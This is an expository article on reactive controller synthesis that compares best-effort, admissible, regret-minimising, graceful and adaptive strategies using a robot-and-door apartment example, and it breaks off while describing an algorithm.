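# Adaptive strategies in reactive synthesis: exploiting a partly cooperative environment and the risk of deception

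## Controller synthesis as a game against a hostile environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formal statement of what the controller must achieve. It applies to reactive systems, which exchange signals with their environment indefinitely, such as hardware circuits, communication protocols and robot control software. A designer writes a specification that defines which infinite runs count as good. An algorithm then either returns a controller that produces only good runs, whatever the environment does, or proves that no such controller exists. An adaptive controller goes beyond this guarantee by getting a better result when the environment plays worse than a perfect enemy would. The risk is that an environment may look helpful in order to mislead the controller.

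The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment picks the inputs and the controller answers with outputs, and the controller wins if the infinite sequence they produce satisfies the specification. Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. Every request must eventually receive a grant, and the clients may never hold grants at the same time. One correct arbiter ignores the requests and alternates between the clients. Synthesis guarantees only that the controller satisfies the specification, so the designer can't count on any behavior the specification doesn't require.

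### The game on a graph

The playing field, or arena, is a directed graph. Its nodes are the positions of the game, and each position belongs either to the controller or to the environment. The owner of the current position chooses which outgoing edge to follow. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room of an apartment whose doors it does not control. With the apartment cut down to a kitchen, a bedroom and a single door, four positions are enough:

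| Position | Situation | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | robot in the kitchen, door open | controller | K (stay) or T (drive at the door) |
| T | robot at the threshold, door still open | environment | B (let it through) or S (shut the door) |
| S | robot in the kitchen, door shut | environment | S (keep it shut) or K (reopen it) |
| B | robot in the bedroom, door open | controller | K (drive back) |

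A play is an infinite path through this graph. In the play K, T, B, K, T, B and so on, the robot gets through every time. In K, T, S, K, T, S and so on, the door shuts in front of it every time. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's next move after every finite path ending at one of that player's positions. The rule "from K, always go to T" needs no memory because it depends only on the present position. The rule "try the door, but stay in K for good once it has shut twice" needs memory because K is the same position whether or not the door has shut twice. Finite memory, in effect a small state machine running alongside the play, is enough for the games that arise from the usual specification logics.

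A strategy for the controller is winning if it satisfies the specification no matter how the environment moves. The winning region is the set of positions from which the controller has a winning strategy.

Algorithms find winning regions by working backwards. In the simpler case where the robot only has to reach the bedroom once, the algorithm starts with the set {B}. It repeatedly adds any controller position with at least one move into the set and any environment position whose moves all lead into the set, until nothing changes. Here T does not qualify, because the environment can go from T to S. Neither does K, which leads only to itself and T, nor S, which leads only to itself and K. The set therefore remains {B}, so the robot cannot force its way from the kitchen into the bedroom.

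### Specifications with assumptions

Most specifications for such games use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to propositional logic. "Always p", written □p, means that p holds at every step. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p holds at some step, now or later. Combining the operators gives □◇p, "infinitely often p", which means that at every step p will hold again later, and ◇□p, "eventually always p", which means that p fails only finitely many times. For any property p, □p implies ◇□p, which implies □◇p, which implies ◇p.

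An observer can tell when a property like "the robot never hits a wall" has been violated, because a collision is a definite event. But no finite observation can settle a property like "the door opens infinitely often", since a door that has stayed shut for a year may still open tomorrow.

The robot cannot clean a room behind a door that never opens. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis*, a 2015 paper on robots in buildings, notes that the environment can defeat such a robot simply by keeping a couple of doors closed forever, and adds the natural assumption that every door always eventually reopens. Designers therefore tend to write specifications as implications: if the environment keeps its assumptions, the controller must deliver its guarantees. The most widely used version is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

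□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ → □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ

Each Aᵢ and each Gⱼ is a set of positions. For the vacuum cleaner, Aᵢ contains the positions in which door i is open, and Gⱼ contains those in which the robot is in room j. The condition is then that if every door opens infinitely often, the robot visits every room infinitely often.

GR(1) is popular largely because synthesis from it is fast. Synthesis from full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, gave an algorithm for GR(1) that needs on the order of mnN² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states of the design, and used it to synthesize the arbiter of an industrial bus. N itself grows exponentially with the number of variables, but synthesis is quick for modest designs. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*,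 specified a real Lego robot with 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees. An ordinary laptop took 0.2 seconds to establish that a controller existed and another 1.8 seconds to build one with 3,412 states.

Full LTL is also becoming more tractable in practice. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses a large reasoning model to write a candidate circuit and a model checker to either prove it correct or return a run that violates the specification. With GPT-5.5 and two rounds of this feedback, the method solved 92% of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 synthesis competition, against 82% for the best dedicated tool. When no controller existed, the model had to write an environment strategy that proved this. However, faster synthesis does not correct a specification that misstates the intended behavior, as the implication from assumptions to guarantees often does.

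### Why the environment plays the enemy

The standard theory assumes an antagonistic environment, one that does whatever hurts the controller most, even though nothing in the apartment suggests that whoever opens and shuts the door is hostile to the vacuum cleaner. The assumption is justified because a winning strategy satisfies the specification in every play that follows it, including the play that the real environment produces, whether that environment is a person with plans of their own or a draught in the hallway. The designer can therefore ignore the environment's aims. In *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) call full antagonism a "bold abstraction" of reality and say it is popular because it is simple and sound.

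It is also easy to go wrong without assuming a hostile environment. Two early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic reduced the problem to satisfiability, which only requires that some run satisfy the formula. The play K, T, B, K, T, B, … satisfies it because the robot visits both rooms infinitely often. But this play requires the environment to open the door at the right times, which the controller cannot force it to do.

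*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) points out that the same abstraction makes past observations useless to a classical controller, because an environment that may do anything within its limits may also change its behaviour at any moment. The controller must therefore treat an occupant who has held the door open a thousand times as the same threat as a stranger.

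### What the abstraction costs

In the four-position apartment, the assumption is now that the door is open infinitely often, and the guarantee is that the robot visits both rooms infinitely often. The environment can win by shutting the door from T and reopening it from S. The door is then open infinitely often, as assumed, but never when the robot would cross. If the robot stays in K, the door stays open and the bedroom stays dirty. The controller therefore loses from every position, so the winning region is empty and the algorithm returns "unrealizable". Yet driving at the door whenever it is open is a sensible strategy, and it would get the bedroom cleaned with almost any actual occupant. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* gives a similar example in which a robot and a human share a set of lanes. No controller can keep them apart, because the human can always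 move into the robot's lane.

The usual remedy is to strengthen the assumption. Suppose the designer adds that every attempt at the door is eventually followed by a passage into the bedroom. A robot that keeps trying now wins, but so does one that stops trying after the first refusal and stays in the kitchen forever. Once it stops, the environment can no longer let it through, so the assumption is false and the implication is true.

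Such a win meets the specification without serving its purpose, and it becomes easier if the robot can act on the door. Suppose we add a fifth position P, in which the robot has pushed the door shut and parked against it, with an edge from K to P and another from P to itself. Under the original assumption, adding P expands the winning region from the empty set to the whole arena. Either the play reaches K, from which the robot moves to P and stays there, or the environment keeps the door shut itself. In both cases the door stops opening, the assumption fails, and the controller meets its specification without cleaning the bedroom again. Krishna and colleagues mention the slammed door and the blocked door as faults of the same example, but the two need different arenas, because a robot that can reach a door and hold it shut always has a winning strategy.

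*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the owners a victory if no player gets hurt, then injures a player in the last few minutes. Some tools use a stricter reading of the implication, which requires the controller to respect its safety guarantees for as long as the environment respects its safety assumptions. That removes some of these wins, but not those that depend on "eventually" and "infinitely often", as the wins in the doors example do.

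Synthesis tools produce such controllers in practice. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) set a robot to travel back and forth between two corners of a six-cell maze, assuming that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners. Both robots can do this if each waits for the other to clear the middle. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to leave, drives into one of the corners the second has to revisit, and stays there forever. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language, reports that specifications permitting this are common, and the language's tools include a check for them. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors for several robot tasks, including quadcopter flight. With one version of the assumption about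 retries, a formally correct strategy could enter a cycle from which the robot's goal was unreachable. They now audit every strategy before it runs on a robot. Graceful strategies, which always leave the environment able to keep its assumptions, rule out the blocked door from the start.

Even a controller that never interferes with the environment may do much less than it could. Suppose a robot cleans an apartment with five doors and one of them jams. One assumption has failed, so the implication holds whatever the robot does next, and a correct controller may stop cleaning altogether although four doors still work. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st appears, the controller may stop serving all of them and still count as correct. The implication is violated only when the assumptions hold and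 the guarantees fail, and the other three combinations count as equally good.

Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with grades does not solve this problem by itself. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) uses a logic that grades "always p" on five levels: always, eventually always, infinitely often, at least once, never. A designer can then look for the controller's enforceable value, the best grade it can guarantee whatever the environment does. But an ordinary winning strategy for that grade need not exceed it when the environment would allow more. Suppose the four-position apartment grades each play by how often the robot gets into the bedroom. From K the enforceable value is "never". Every strategy guarantees that much, including the one that parks in the kitchen, so nothing in the algorithm favours a robot that tries the door. If the occupant carelessly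 leaves the door open, the parked robot still never enters the bedroom. Adaptive strategies are designed to use such opportunities.

In this apartment the robot loses nothing by trying, because a refusal only sends it back to K. Suppose instead that the door can lock behind the robot, and that its charger is in the kitchen. An open door might then be an oversight or a trap, and the robot cannot tell which from the position. A controller designed for a hostile environment can avoid the trap by relying only on what it can enforce, but it also gives up the bedroom when the occupant was merely careless. What can a controller exploit in an environment that is not hostile, and what could it lose if the environment only appears that way?

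## Standards for a good strategy when the environment may help

Requiring a winning strategy doesn't help a designer choose between a robot that keeps trying the bedroom door and one that parks in the kitchen. Researchers have proposed several standards that distinguish the two. These standards differ in how much a controller may give up for the chance of help and in what it may assume about the environment. We can test all of them on the apartment by varying its layout slightly. At first, the robot only has to get into the bedroom once.

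### Dominance and best effort

One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against at least one environment strategy that defeats the other. A dominant strategy dominates every other strategy. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it, so switching to one that succeeds against additional environment strategies always means failing against some that the original could handle.

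Nobody can check this definition by running through all environment strategies, because there are infinitely many. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, use a local test instead (LTLf is a version of LTL for finite runs). It gives every history, meaning the moves made so far, one of three values:

- +1, winning: the controller can force success from here.
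- 0, pending: success depends on what the environment does.
- −1, losing: the controller can no longer succeed, even with help.

A strategy likewise has a value at each history, depending on whether it then succeeds against all, some or none of the remaining environment strategies. It is best-effort exactly when its value matches the history's value at every history it can reach.

In the apartment, every history that has not yet reached the bedroom is pending. A robot that stays in the kitchen forever scores −1 where 0 was available, so it fails the test. A robot that gives up after one refusal also fails, because the history after that refusal is still pending. A robot that keeps trying passes, but so does one that tries the door only once a year, because some conceivable occupant opens it only on that day. No strategy here is dominant, because that would require every pending history to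 offer exactly one move that keeps success possible, and in the kitchen both staying and driving keep it possible.

The standard requires no assumptions about the environment beyond its specification. De Giacomo and colleagues stress that the environment need not be rational, and they base a notion of blame on this. They call the robot inexcusably responsible if it parks, the bedroom stays dirty, and a strategy that dominates parking would have led to a clean room with the same occupant. Not knowing what the occupant would do is no excuse, because the dominating strategy does at least as well as parking against any occupant.

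Best-effort strategies always exist, and when a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A designer can therefore ask for best effort from the start without losing a guaranteed win where one is possible. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that finding a best-effort strategy has the same doubly exponential worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis from LTL.

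De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, describe the algorithm. It starts from a formula for the environment and a formula for the task, and solves three games on one arena:

1. It solves the ordinary game for "environment formula implies task", and keeps the winning region and a winning strategy.
2. It finds the positions from which the environment can still satisfy its own formula, and discards the others.
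3. In what remains, it computes a strategy that would satisfy both formulas if the environment cooperated.

The controller follows the winning strategy inside the winning region and the cooperative strategy everywhere else. The fastest of three implementations used a single arena for all the games and outperformed leading tools that compute only winning strategies.

This construction also limits what an environment can achieve by pretending to help. A best-effort controller never leaves the winning region, so false help cannot draw it away from a success it could force. The occupant can at most keep it driving at the door forever.

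Best effort recognizes only success and failure, which is too coarse for a specification with several goals. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers a robot that can guarantee visits to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5, depending on a choice the environment makes. The paper's "max-observation" synthesis uses the environment's observed behavior and never does worse than maximizing the guarantee alone. Adaptive strategies apply a similar idea to graded specifications. Costs raise a different problem, because a strategy may then have to choose between a low-cost success that needs the environment's help and a higher-cost success that doesn't.

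### Admissible strategies and the price of hope

Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, study games in which each controller move has a positive cost and the controller wants to reach a goal as cheaply as possible. A play that never reaches the goal costs infinity. For a history h and a controller strategy σ, they define two values, where τ ranges over the environment's strategies:

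cVal(h, σ) = inf over τ of the cost of the play

aVal(h, σ) = sup over τ of the cost of the play

The cooperative value cVal of a controller strategy is its cost if the environment helps as much as it can, and the adversarial value aVal is its cost if the environment hinders as much as it can. When no strategy is specified, cVal(h) and aVal(h) are the lowest of these costs that any controller strategy achieves. In a cost game, aVal(h) is the enforceable value.

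Dominance also applies to costs. One strategy dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less, and a strategy is admissible if no other dominates it. Muvvala and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, adapted here as a new floor plan. From the kitchen, the robot can enter a lobby in front of the bedroom door, at a cost of 1. It cannot go back from the lobby, so if the occupant keeps the door shut, it can only keep trying. The robot can instead take a corridor that nobody can close, which forks after a first stretch costing 1. One branch always costs 9 more. The other costs 9 more if the occupant has left things lying about and 2 more if it is clear.

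| Strategy | Cost if the occupant hinders | Cost if the occupant helps | Winning | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, fixed turning | 10 | 10 | yes | no |
| Corridor, variable turning | 10 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lobby | infinite | 1 | no | yes |

The variable turning dominates the fixed one, since it never costs more and may cost less. Neither corridor strategy dominates the lobby strategy, because if the occupant opens the door at once, the lobby costs 1 and the corridor at least 3. So the lobby strategy is admissible even though it may never reach the bedroom, and the fixed turning, which always reaches it, is not.

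This holds beyond the example. Muvvala and colleagues prove that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets one of two conditions at each of the controller's turns. The first is that cVal(h, σ) < aVal(h), so with help the strategy would beat the best guarantee available. The second is that the strategy's cost is certain and equals aVal(h), and no strategy with the same guarantee could do better with help. The lobby meets the first condition because 1 is less than 10. That condition does not limit the cost if the help does not come.

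In a yes-or-no game, an admissible controller never gives up a success it can force, but in a game with costs it may give one up for the chance of a lower-cost one. An occupant who wants to strand the robot can exploit this by holding the bedroom door open until the robot is in the lobby. Admissibility allows the robot to trust the open door but does not favor doing so. Some other criterion must therefore decide between the corridor and the lobby, and a pretense would work by influencing that decision.

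One of the paper's robot-arm examples has the same structure. The arm can finish its task by placing a box in a spot that only it can reach or, with less effort, in an area it shares with a human. An admissible strategy may use the shared area, and it succeeds if the human cooperates. But once the box is there, the human can force the arm to fail its task.

Muvvala and colleagues therefore propose admissible winning strategies, which are admissible and also guarantee success from every history where some strategy can. This requirement rules out the lobby but still allows the corridor with its variable turning. Such strategies always exist, although they may need memory. The algorithm unrolls the game into a tree up to a fixed cost budget, computes the two values at each node, and searches forward from the start for moves that pass the test.

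The added condition guarantees success but does not limit its cost. Suppose that a robot refused at the door returned to the kitchen instead of getting stuck in the lobby. It could then try the door three times, at a cost of 1 each, and take the corridor if all three attempts failed. That strategy is admissible and winning, yet an occupant who repeatedly seemed ready to help and then refused could push its cost from 10 to 13. The designer can prevent this by setting a budget of 10. A stricter option is what the paper calls a worst-case cooperative optimal strategy, which has the best outcome with help among the strategies with the lowest guaranteed cost. There is always at least one such strategy that needs no memory. In the corridor game it is again the variable turning, which lets the robot benefit from a clear floor without raising its guaranteed cost.

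### Regret

A controller can also judge its choice by hindsight. Regret is the gap between what it obtained and the most it could have obtained had it known the environment's strategy in advance. Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret*, define the regret of a strategy σ as

reg(σ) = sup over τ of [ sup over σ′ of Val(σ′, τ) − Val(σ, τ) ]

where Val is now a payoff, so higher is better. In their example the payoff is the long-run average per step, called the mean payoff. As a floor plan, the robot starts in the kitchen and tries either the bedroom door or the hall door. If the occupant lets it into the bedroom, it stays there and averages 2. If the occupant lets it into the hall, it stays there and averages 1. A refusal sends it back to the kitchen. Endless refusals at the bedroom door average 0, and endless refusals at the hall door average 1/2, so 1/2 is the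 most the robot can guarantee.

If the robot always tries the bedroom, its regret is greatest when the occupant always refuses it there but would have let it into the hall. The robot then gets 0 when it could have had 1, for a regret of 1. If it always tries the hall, its regret is greatest when the occupant always refuses it there but would have let it into the bedroom. It then gets 1/2 when it could have had 2, for a regret of 3/2. Always trying the bedroom therefore minimizes regret, although the robot may get nothing when it could have secured 1/2.

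Hunter and colleagues say that minimizing regret usually leads to solutions that agree with common sense, but this example is less reassuring when the environment may only be pretending to help. Regret is measured in hindsight, and the formula counts favors the occupant never had to grant, such as opening a door the robot didn't try. The possibility of such a favor is enough to make the robot risk an outcome it could have guaranteed.

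In the corridor game, the outcome also depends on the cost the designer assigns to failure. Regret is now the cost incurred minus the lowest cost possible in hindsight. The lobby's regret is infinite because the robot may never arrive, so the corridor is the better choice, with a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. If someone instead carries the robot from the lobby to the bedroom after one refusal, at a total cost of 11, the lobby's regret falls to 11 − 3 = 8. A robot that minimizes regret then goes to the lobby, even though the corridor has the lower guaranteed cost.

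Regret can be lower if the designer can rule out some environments. Suppose the occupant is known to be memoryless, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same position. The robot can then try the bedroom once. If it gets in, it has the best possible payoff. If it doesn't, the bedroom door will never open, so the robot tries the hall from then on and gets whatever the hall can yield. Its regret is 0 in both cases, because a single failed attempt has no effect on a long-run average.

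Memoryless play is a reasonable model when the environment is fixed but unknown. Hunter and colleagues cite the Canadian traveler's problem, in which a driver discovers on the way which roads snow has closed. Those roads don't reopen in response to the driver's moves. But an occupant with their own plans might well open the bedroom after refusing once, and a robot that had concluded it would stay closed would miss the chance. The robot would still get at least 1/2, because in this layout a failed attempt leads back to the kitchen. In the lobby, where there is no way back, the same experiment could make it fail the whole task.

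Restricting the environment can make the computation harder. For mean payoff, if the environment may play anything, deciding whether the controller can keep its regret below a given bound is as hard as solving an ordinary mean-payoff game. If the environment is memoryless, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder. If the environment plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of position, like disturbances from the weather, the problem is undecidable.

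### Leaving the environment able to cooperate

So far the controller has only had to make use of help. It should also avoid making help impossible. The robot that parks against the door does exactly that. Chatterjee, Horn and Löding (2010), in *Obliging games*, proposed a remedy in which the controller has two objectives. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, state the conditions precisely:

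- Every play that follows the strategy satisfies a strong objective.
- Every finite history that follows the strategy has some continuation, with the controller still following it, that satisfies a weak objective.

For a GR(1) specification, the strong objective is the implication from assumptions to guarantees, and the weak objective is that all the assumptions hold. A strategy that meets both conditions is graceful. On a play where both objectives hold, the guarantees hold too.

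Parking against the door is not graceful, and a robot that is not allowed to park loses as before. The five-position apartment therefore has a winning strategy but no graceful one. Requiring gracefulness rules out the false success and shows that the original assumption was too weak.

Under the stronger assumption that the robot eventually gets into the bedroom after every attempt, a robot that keeps trying is winning and graceful. One that stops for good after a refusal is still winning, because the implication alone doesn't require it to keep trying. But it isn't graceful, because it leaves the occupant no way to answer the last attempt.

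Hausmann and Piterman solve such games by having the controller propose an infinite play that satisfies both objectives, such as kitchen, threshold, bedroom, repeated forever. The environment may follow the proposal or deviate at any position where it chooses the next move, for example by shutting the door when the play reaches the threshold. The controller must then propose a new play from there. If the environment deviates infinitely often, the resulting play must still satisfy the strong objective. They used this approach to show that the memory a controller needs grows only linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were in general exponential.

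A graceful strategy achieves its strong objective even against a hostile environment, so feigned cooperation can't make it fail that objective. This protection is limited, however. Hausmann and Piterman note that the controller may still satisfy the strong objective in most interactions by making an assumption fail, provided a cooperative continuation always remains. Krishna and colleagues object that work on graceful strategies doesn't address environments that satisfy only some of the assumptions. Combining gracefulness with strategies robust to broken assumptions would take doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, so they have the controller learn which assumptions hold instead. Nayak and colleagues formally link gracefulness to adaptivity by proving that a strongly adaptive strategy exists exactly when suitable graceful strategies exist in a family of obliging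 games.

### Crediting the environment with aims

The remaining standards give the environment an objective of its own. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) compares several of them. Cooperative synthesis requires only a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together satisfy both objectives. It guarantees nothing if the environment departs from its strategy, so the designer must in effect control both players. Assume-guarantee synthesis also requires each player's strategy to achieve that player's objective in every play where the other player's objective is achieved.

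The appeal of this standard, as Bloem and colleagues explain, is that one can replace the other component with any that still satisfies its own specification. But the controller's behavior may decide whether a replacement can satisfy it. In an example from Brenguier and colleagues, a scheduler grants requests from a device driver. Both follow one exact routine, and at the slightest deviation the scheduler stops granting anything while the driver requests everything all the time. This pair counts as a solution under cooperative and assume-guarantee synthesis. Yet any new driver with different timing would fail its own specification because the scheduler would stop granting its requests, so the guarantee would not cover that driver.

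Suppose that the occupant of the apartment also wants the robot to clean the bedroom regularly. Assume-guarantee synthesis accepts an equally bad solution here, in which the robot keeps coming as long as it is let in but parks against the door forever after a single refusal. The cleaning would end even if the occupant had only pushed the door carelessly.

Brenguier and colleagues propose assume-admissible synthesis instead. The controller's strategy must be admissible for its own objective and win against every environment strategy that is admissible for the environment's objective. The rationale is that a sensible player would not use a dominated strategy. The scheduler, for example, must serve any driver that never repeats a pending request and always eventually makes a new one, whatever its timing. The two sides need not agree on a routine. If some players switch to other admissible strategies,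 the rest still achieve their objectives, which is not true of cooperative or assume-guarantee synthesis.

How much this assumption helps depends on the arena. Suppose the bedroom door jams forever once anyone shuts it on the robot. If the occupant wants the bedroom cleaned, shutting the door would make that impossible, so every admissible strategy for the occupant lets the robot through, and a robot that keeps trying wins. The original door can reopen, and an occupant might open it only to a robot that has first paused in the kitchen. This rule is admissible because some robots would give up after easy entry but keep returning after a refusal. A robot that never pauses there would never get in. No robot strategy wins against all such occupants, so assume-admissible synthesis finds no solution even though both players want the same thing.

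If the robot is wrong about the occupant's aim, its guarantee no longer holds. At the door that jams, an occupant who didn't care about the bedroom could end the task with one push, but the robot could not have guaranteed entry there anyway. Because its own strategy must be admissible, a controller with a yes-or-no objective never gives up a success it could force, even when it acts on a false belief. Cooperative and assume-guarantee synthesis lack this safeguard.

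An agent's beliefs about others can also change which strategies count as best. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) extends best effort to several agents with their own goals, and defines each agent's best effort relative to a given set of peer strategies. In the corridor game, if that set contained only occupants who open the door at once, the lobby would dominate the corridor and become the only reasonable choice. Adding one occupant who never opens the door would make the corridor admissible again.

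| Standard | What it assumes about the environment | Choice in the apartment | If the help is only apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Only its specification | Keep trying the door | No forceable success lost, but effort may be wasted |
| Admissible, with costs | Nothing | Corridor or lobby | A guaranteed success may be lost |
| Admissible winning | Nothing | Corridor | Success is safe, but its cost may rise |
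| Least regret | Nothing, or a restricted kind of play | Bedroom door; if the occupant is memoryless, one attempt and then the hall | The result may fall below the guarantee |
| Graceful | It may be hostile, but must remain able to keep its assumptions | Keep trying, never block the door | The specification holds, perhaps only because an assumption failed |
| Cooperative | It follows its assigned strategy | Robot tries, occupant opens | Nothing is promised |
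| Assume-guarantee | It achieves its own objective | Keep trying, but perhaps block the door after one refusal | Nothing is promised |
| Assume-admissible | It avoids dominated strategies for a known objective | Keep trying if a refusal would jam the door | The promise fails, but no forceable success is lost |

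## Adaptive strategies that use the opponent's bad moves

The standards so far divide plays into successes and failures or rank them by cost, whereas Nayak and colleagues start from a specification with several grades of satisfaction. Their adaptive controller tracks the best grade it can currently guarantee. When the environment makes a move that raises this grade, the controller switches to a strategy that guarantees the higher grade whatever the environment does afterwards.

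### Five grades of "always"

The grades come from robust linear temporal logic (rLTL), which Tabuada and Neider introduced in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015). In ordinary LTL, "the door is always open" is just as false of a door that sticks once as of a door that never opens. rLTL uses the same formulas but gives each one a value made of four bits. For "always p", the bits answer four questions in turn. Does p hold at every step? Does it hold at every step from some point on? Does it hold infinitely often? Does it ever hold? A yes to any question implies a yes to all the later ones, so only five patterns can occur:

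| Value | How p behaves over the whole play |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step |
| 0111 | It fails, but only finitely many times |
| 0011 | It holds infinitely often and also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | It holds at least once, but only finitely many times |
| 0000 | It never holds |

Tabuada and Neider derive these five cases from how often p holds and how often it fails, distinguishing only between never, finitely many times and infinitely many times. The designer doesn't have to supply weights or costs.

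The grades are mainly meant to repair the implication from assumptions to guarantees. In rLTL, "if A then G" has the value 1111 when G's value is at least as high as A's, and otherwise has G's value. Suppose the specification is "if the hallway is always clear, the robot is always on schedule". If something blocks the hallway only finitely many times, the assumption's value drops to 0111. The robot then fully satisfies the specification only if it is late at most finitely many times. Under ordinary LTL, a single blockage would make the specification true even if the robot were always late.

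However, the scale is coarse. A door that sticks for a minute and one that sticks for ten years both get 0111 if they work forever afterwards. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Being correct is not enough* that the logic distinguishes only between zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. The logic also gives "A and B" the lower of the two values, so several failed assumptions count no more than the worst one.

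rLTL therefore doesn't help the robot in the apartment with five doors, one of them jammed. The guarantee "visit every room infinitely often" takes the value of the least visited room. If the robot can never enter the room behind the jammed door, that value is 0000 whether or not it cleans the others. Krishna and colleagues address this case with strategies that adapt to violated assumptions instead of to poor moves.

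### A slip that one strategy wastes and another uses

The first synthesis algorithm for rLTL took a target value from the designer and looked for a strategy that guarantees at least that value, with no reason to exceed it. Nayak and colleagues show what this costs in a game with six positions and the specification "always p":

| Position | Does p hold? | Who chooses | Moves that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
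| 0 | yes | controller | to 1 or 2 |
| 1 | no | environment | to 2 or 4 |
| 2 | yes | nobody | to 3 |
| 3 | no | controller | to 2 |
| 4 | no | controller | to 0 or 5 |
| 5 | yes | nobody | stay in 5 |

Suppose the play starts at 0 and the controller moves to 1. The environment's best reply is to move to 2. The play then alternates between 2 and 3, so p holds at every other step and the result is 0011. The controller can't guarantee more than this from the start.

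One ordinary strategy that guarantees 0011 moves from 0 to 1, from 3 to 2, and from 4 back to 0. A perfect opponent never moves to 4, but if the environment does, the controller could move to 5 and stay there. Then p would fail only finitely many times, and the result would be 0111. The ordinary strategy instead returns to 0, so the environment soon has another turn at 1, where it can correct its mistake by choosing 2.

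The adaptive strategy differs only at 4, where it goes to 5. Since both strategies guarantee 0011 from the start, they are equally good in the worst case.

Sometimes the controller can use a slip only if it remembers how it reached its current position. In another of the paper's games, the environment moves first and may go to position 2 directly or by way of position 1. The specification requires "always p" after the direct route and "always r" after the detour. After the detour, the controller can satisfy the specification completely by moving from position 2 to position 4. After the direct route, the same move would give only 0001, and the best the controller can do is 0011, which it gets by moving back and forth between 2 and 3.

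### Enforceable values and bad moves

A controller strategy enforces a value b from a history h if every play that continues h under this strategy has a value of at least b. The enforceable value val(h) is the highest value that any controller strategy enforces from h. With this notation, the two central definitions are short:

- A move by the environment from history h to position v is bad if val(hv) > val(h).
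- A strategy is adaptive if it enforces val(h) from every history h.

After every history, an adaptive strategy must achieve the best result that is still enforceable, whereas an ordinary optimal strategy has to do this only from the start of the play. These histories include ones the strategy would never produce itself, such as one in which a faulty wheel sent the robot the wrong way.

In the six-position game, the enforceable value is 0011 after the history 0, 1. The environment's move to 4 raises it to 0111, so it is a bad move. This rise is a secured gain, meaning an improvement the controller can enforce even if the environment is hostile from then on.

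Against an adaptive strategy, the environment can make at most four bad moves in an infinite play. An adaptive controller never lowers the enforceable value, and the environment can't lower it either, because the controller's guarantee already covers every move the environment might make. Each bad move raises the value by at least one grade, so with five grades there can be at most four bad moves, and at most two in a play that starts at 0011.

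An occupant can help a robot more than four times without exceeding this limit, because most help doesn't count as a bad move. In the original apartment, with its kitchen, bedroom and single door, let p mean "the robot is in the bedroom". Before the robot's first visit, the enforceable value is 0000. When the occupant lets it in, the value rises to 0001, so this is a bad move. From then on the occupant can still shut the door forever, so the value stays at 0001 even if the occupant lets the robot in a thousand more times.

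An adaptive robot may therefore park in the kitchen after its first visit to the bedroom, although it might have reached 0011 by continuing to try. It may even park before that visit, as a robot following an ordinary winning strategy may. The definition requires a controller to use the opponent's bad moves, but not to look for them. A best-effort strategy for "visit the bedroom infinitely often" would keep trying in both cases.

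Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a closely related idea from game theory. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines the equilibrium as subgame-perfect if the same holds after every history. In the six-position game, the controller's ordinary strategy and the environment's strategy of always choosing 2 form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because after a move to 4 the controller would do better to go to 5.

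Nayak and colleagues observe that a pair of strategies, one for each player, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when both strategies are adaptive. They prefer to speak of adaptive strategies because the designer builds only the controller and can't choose the environment's strategy. The histories that matter to the designer are those outside the equilibrium, since a real environment may well produce them.

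### Computing an adaptive strategy

The algorithm builds one game for each value and then combines the solutions:

1. For each value b, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the plays with a value of at least b. This automaton is nondeterministic, which means that it may guess how the play will continue.
2. It converts each automaton into a deterministic one, because a controller has to track the play as it happens and can't guess the future. The result is a parity automaton. Each of its states has a number, and it accepts a play if the highest number that recurs forever is even.
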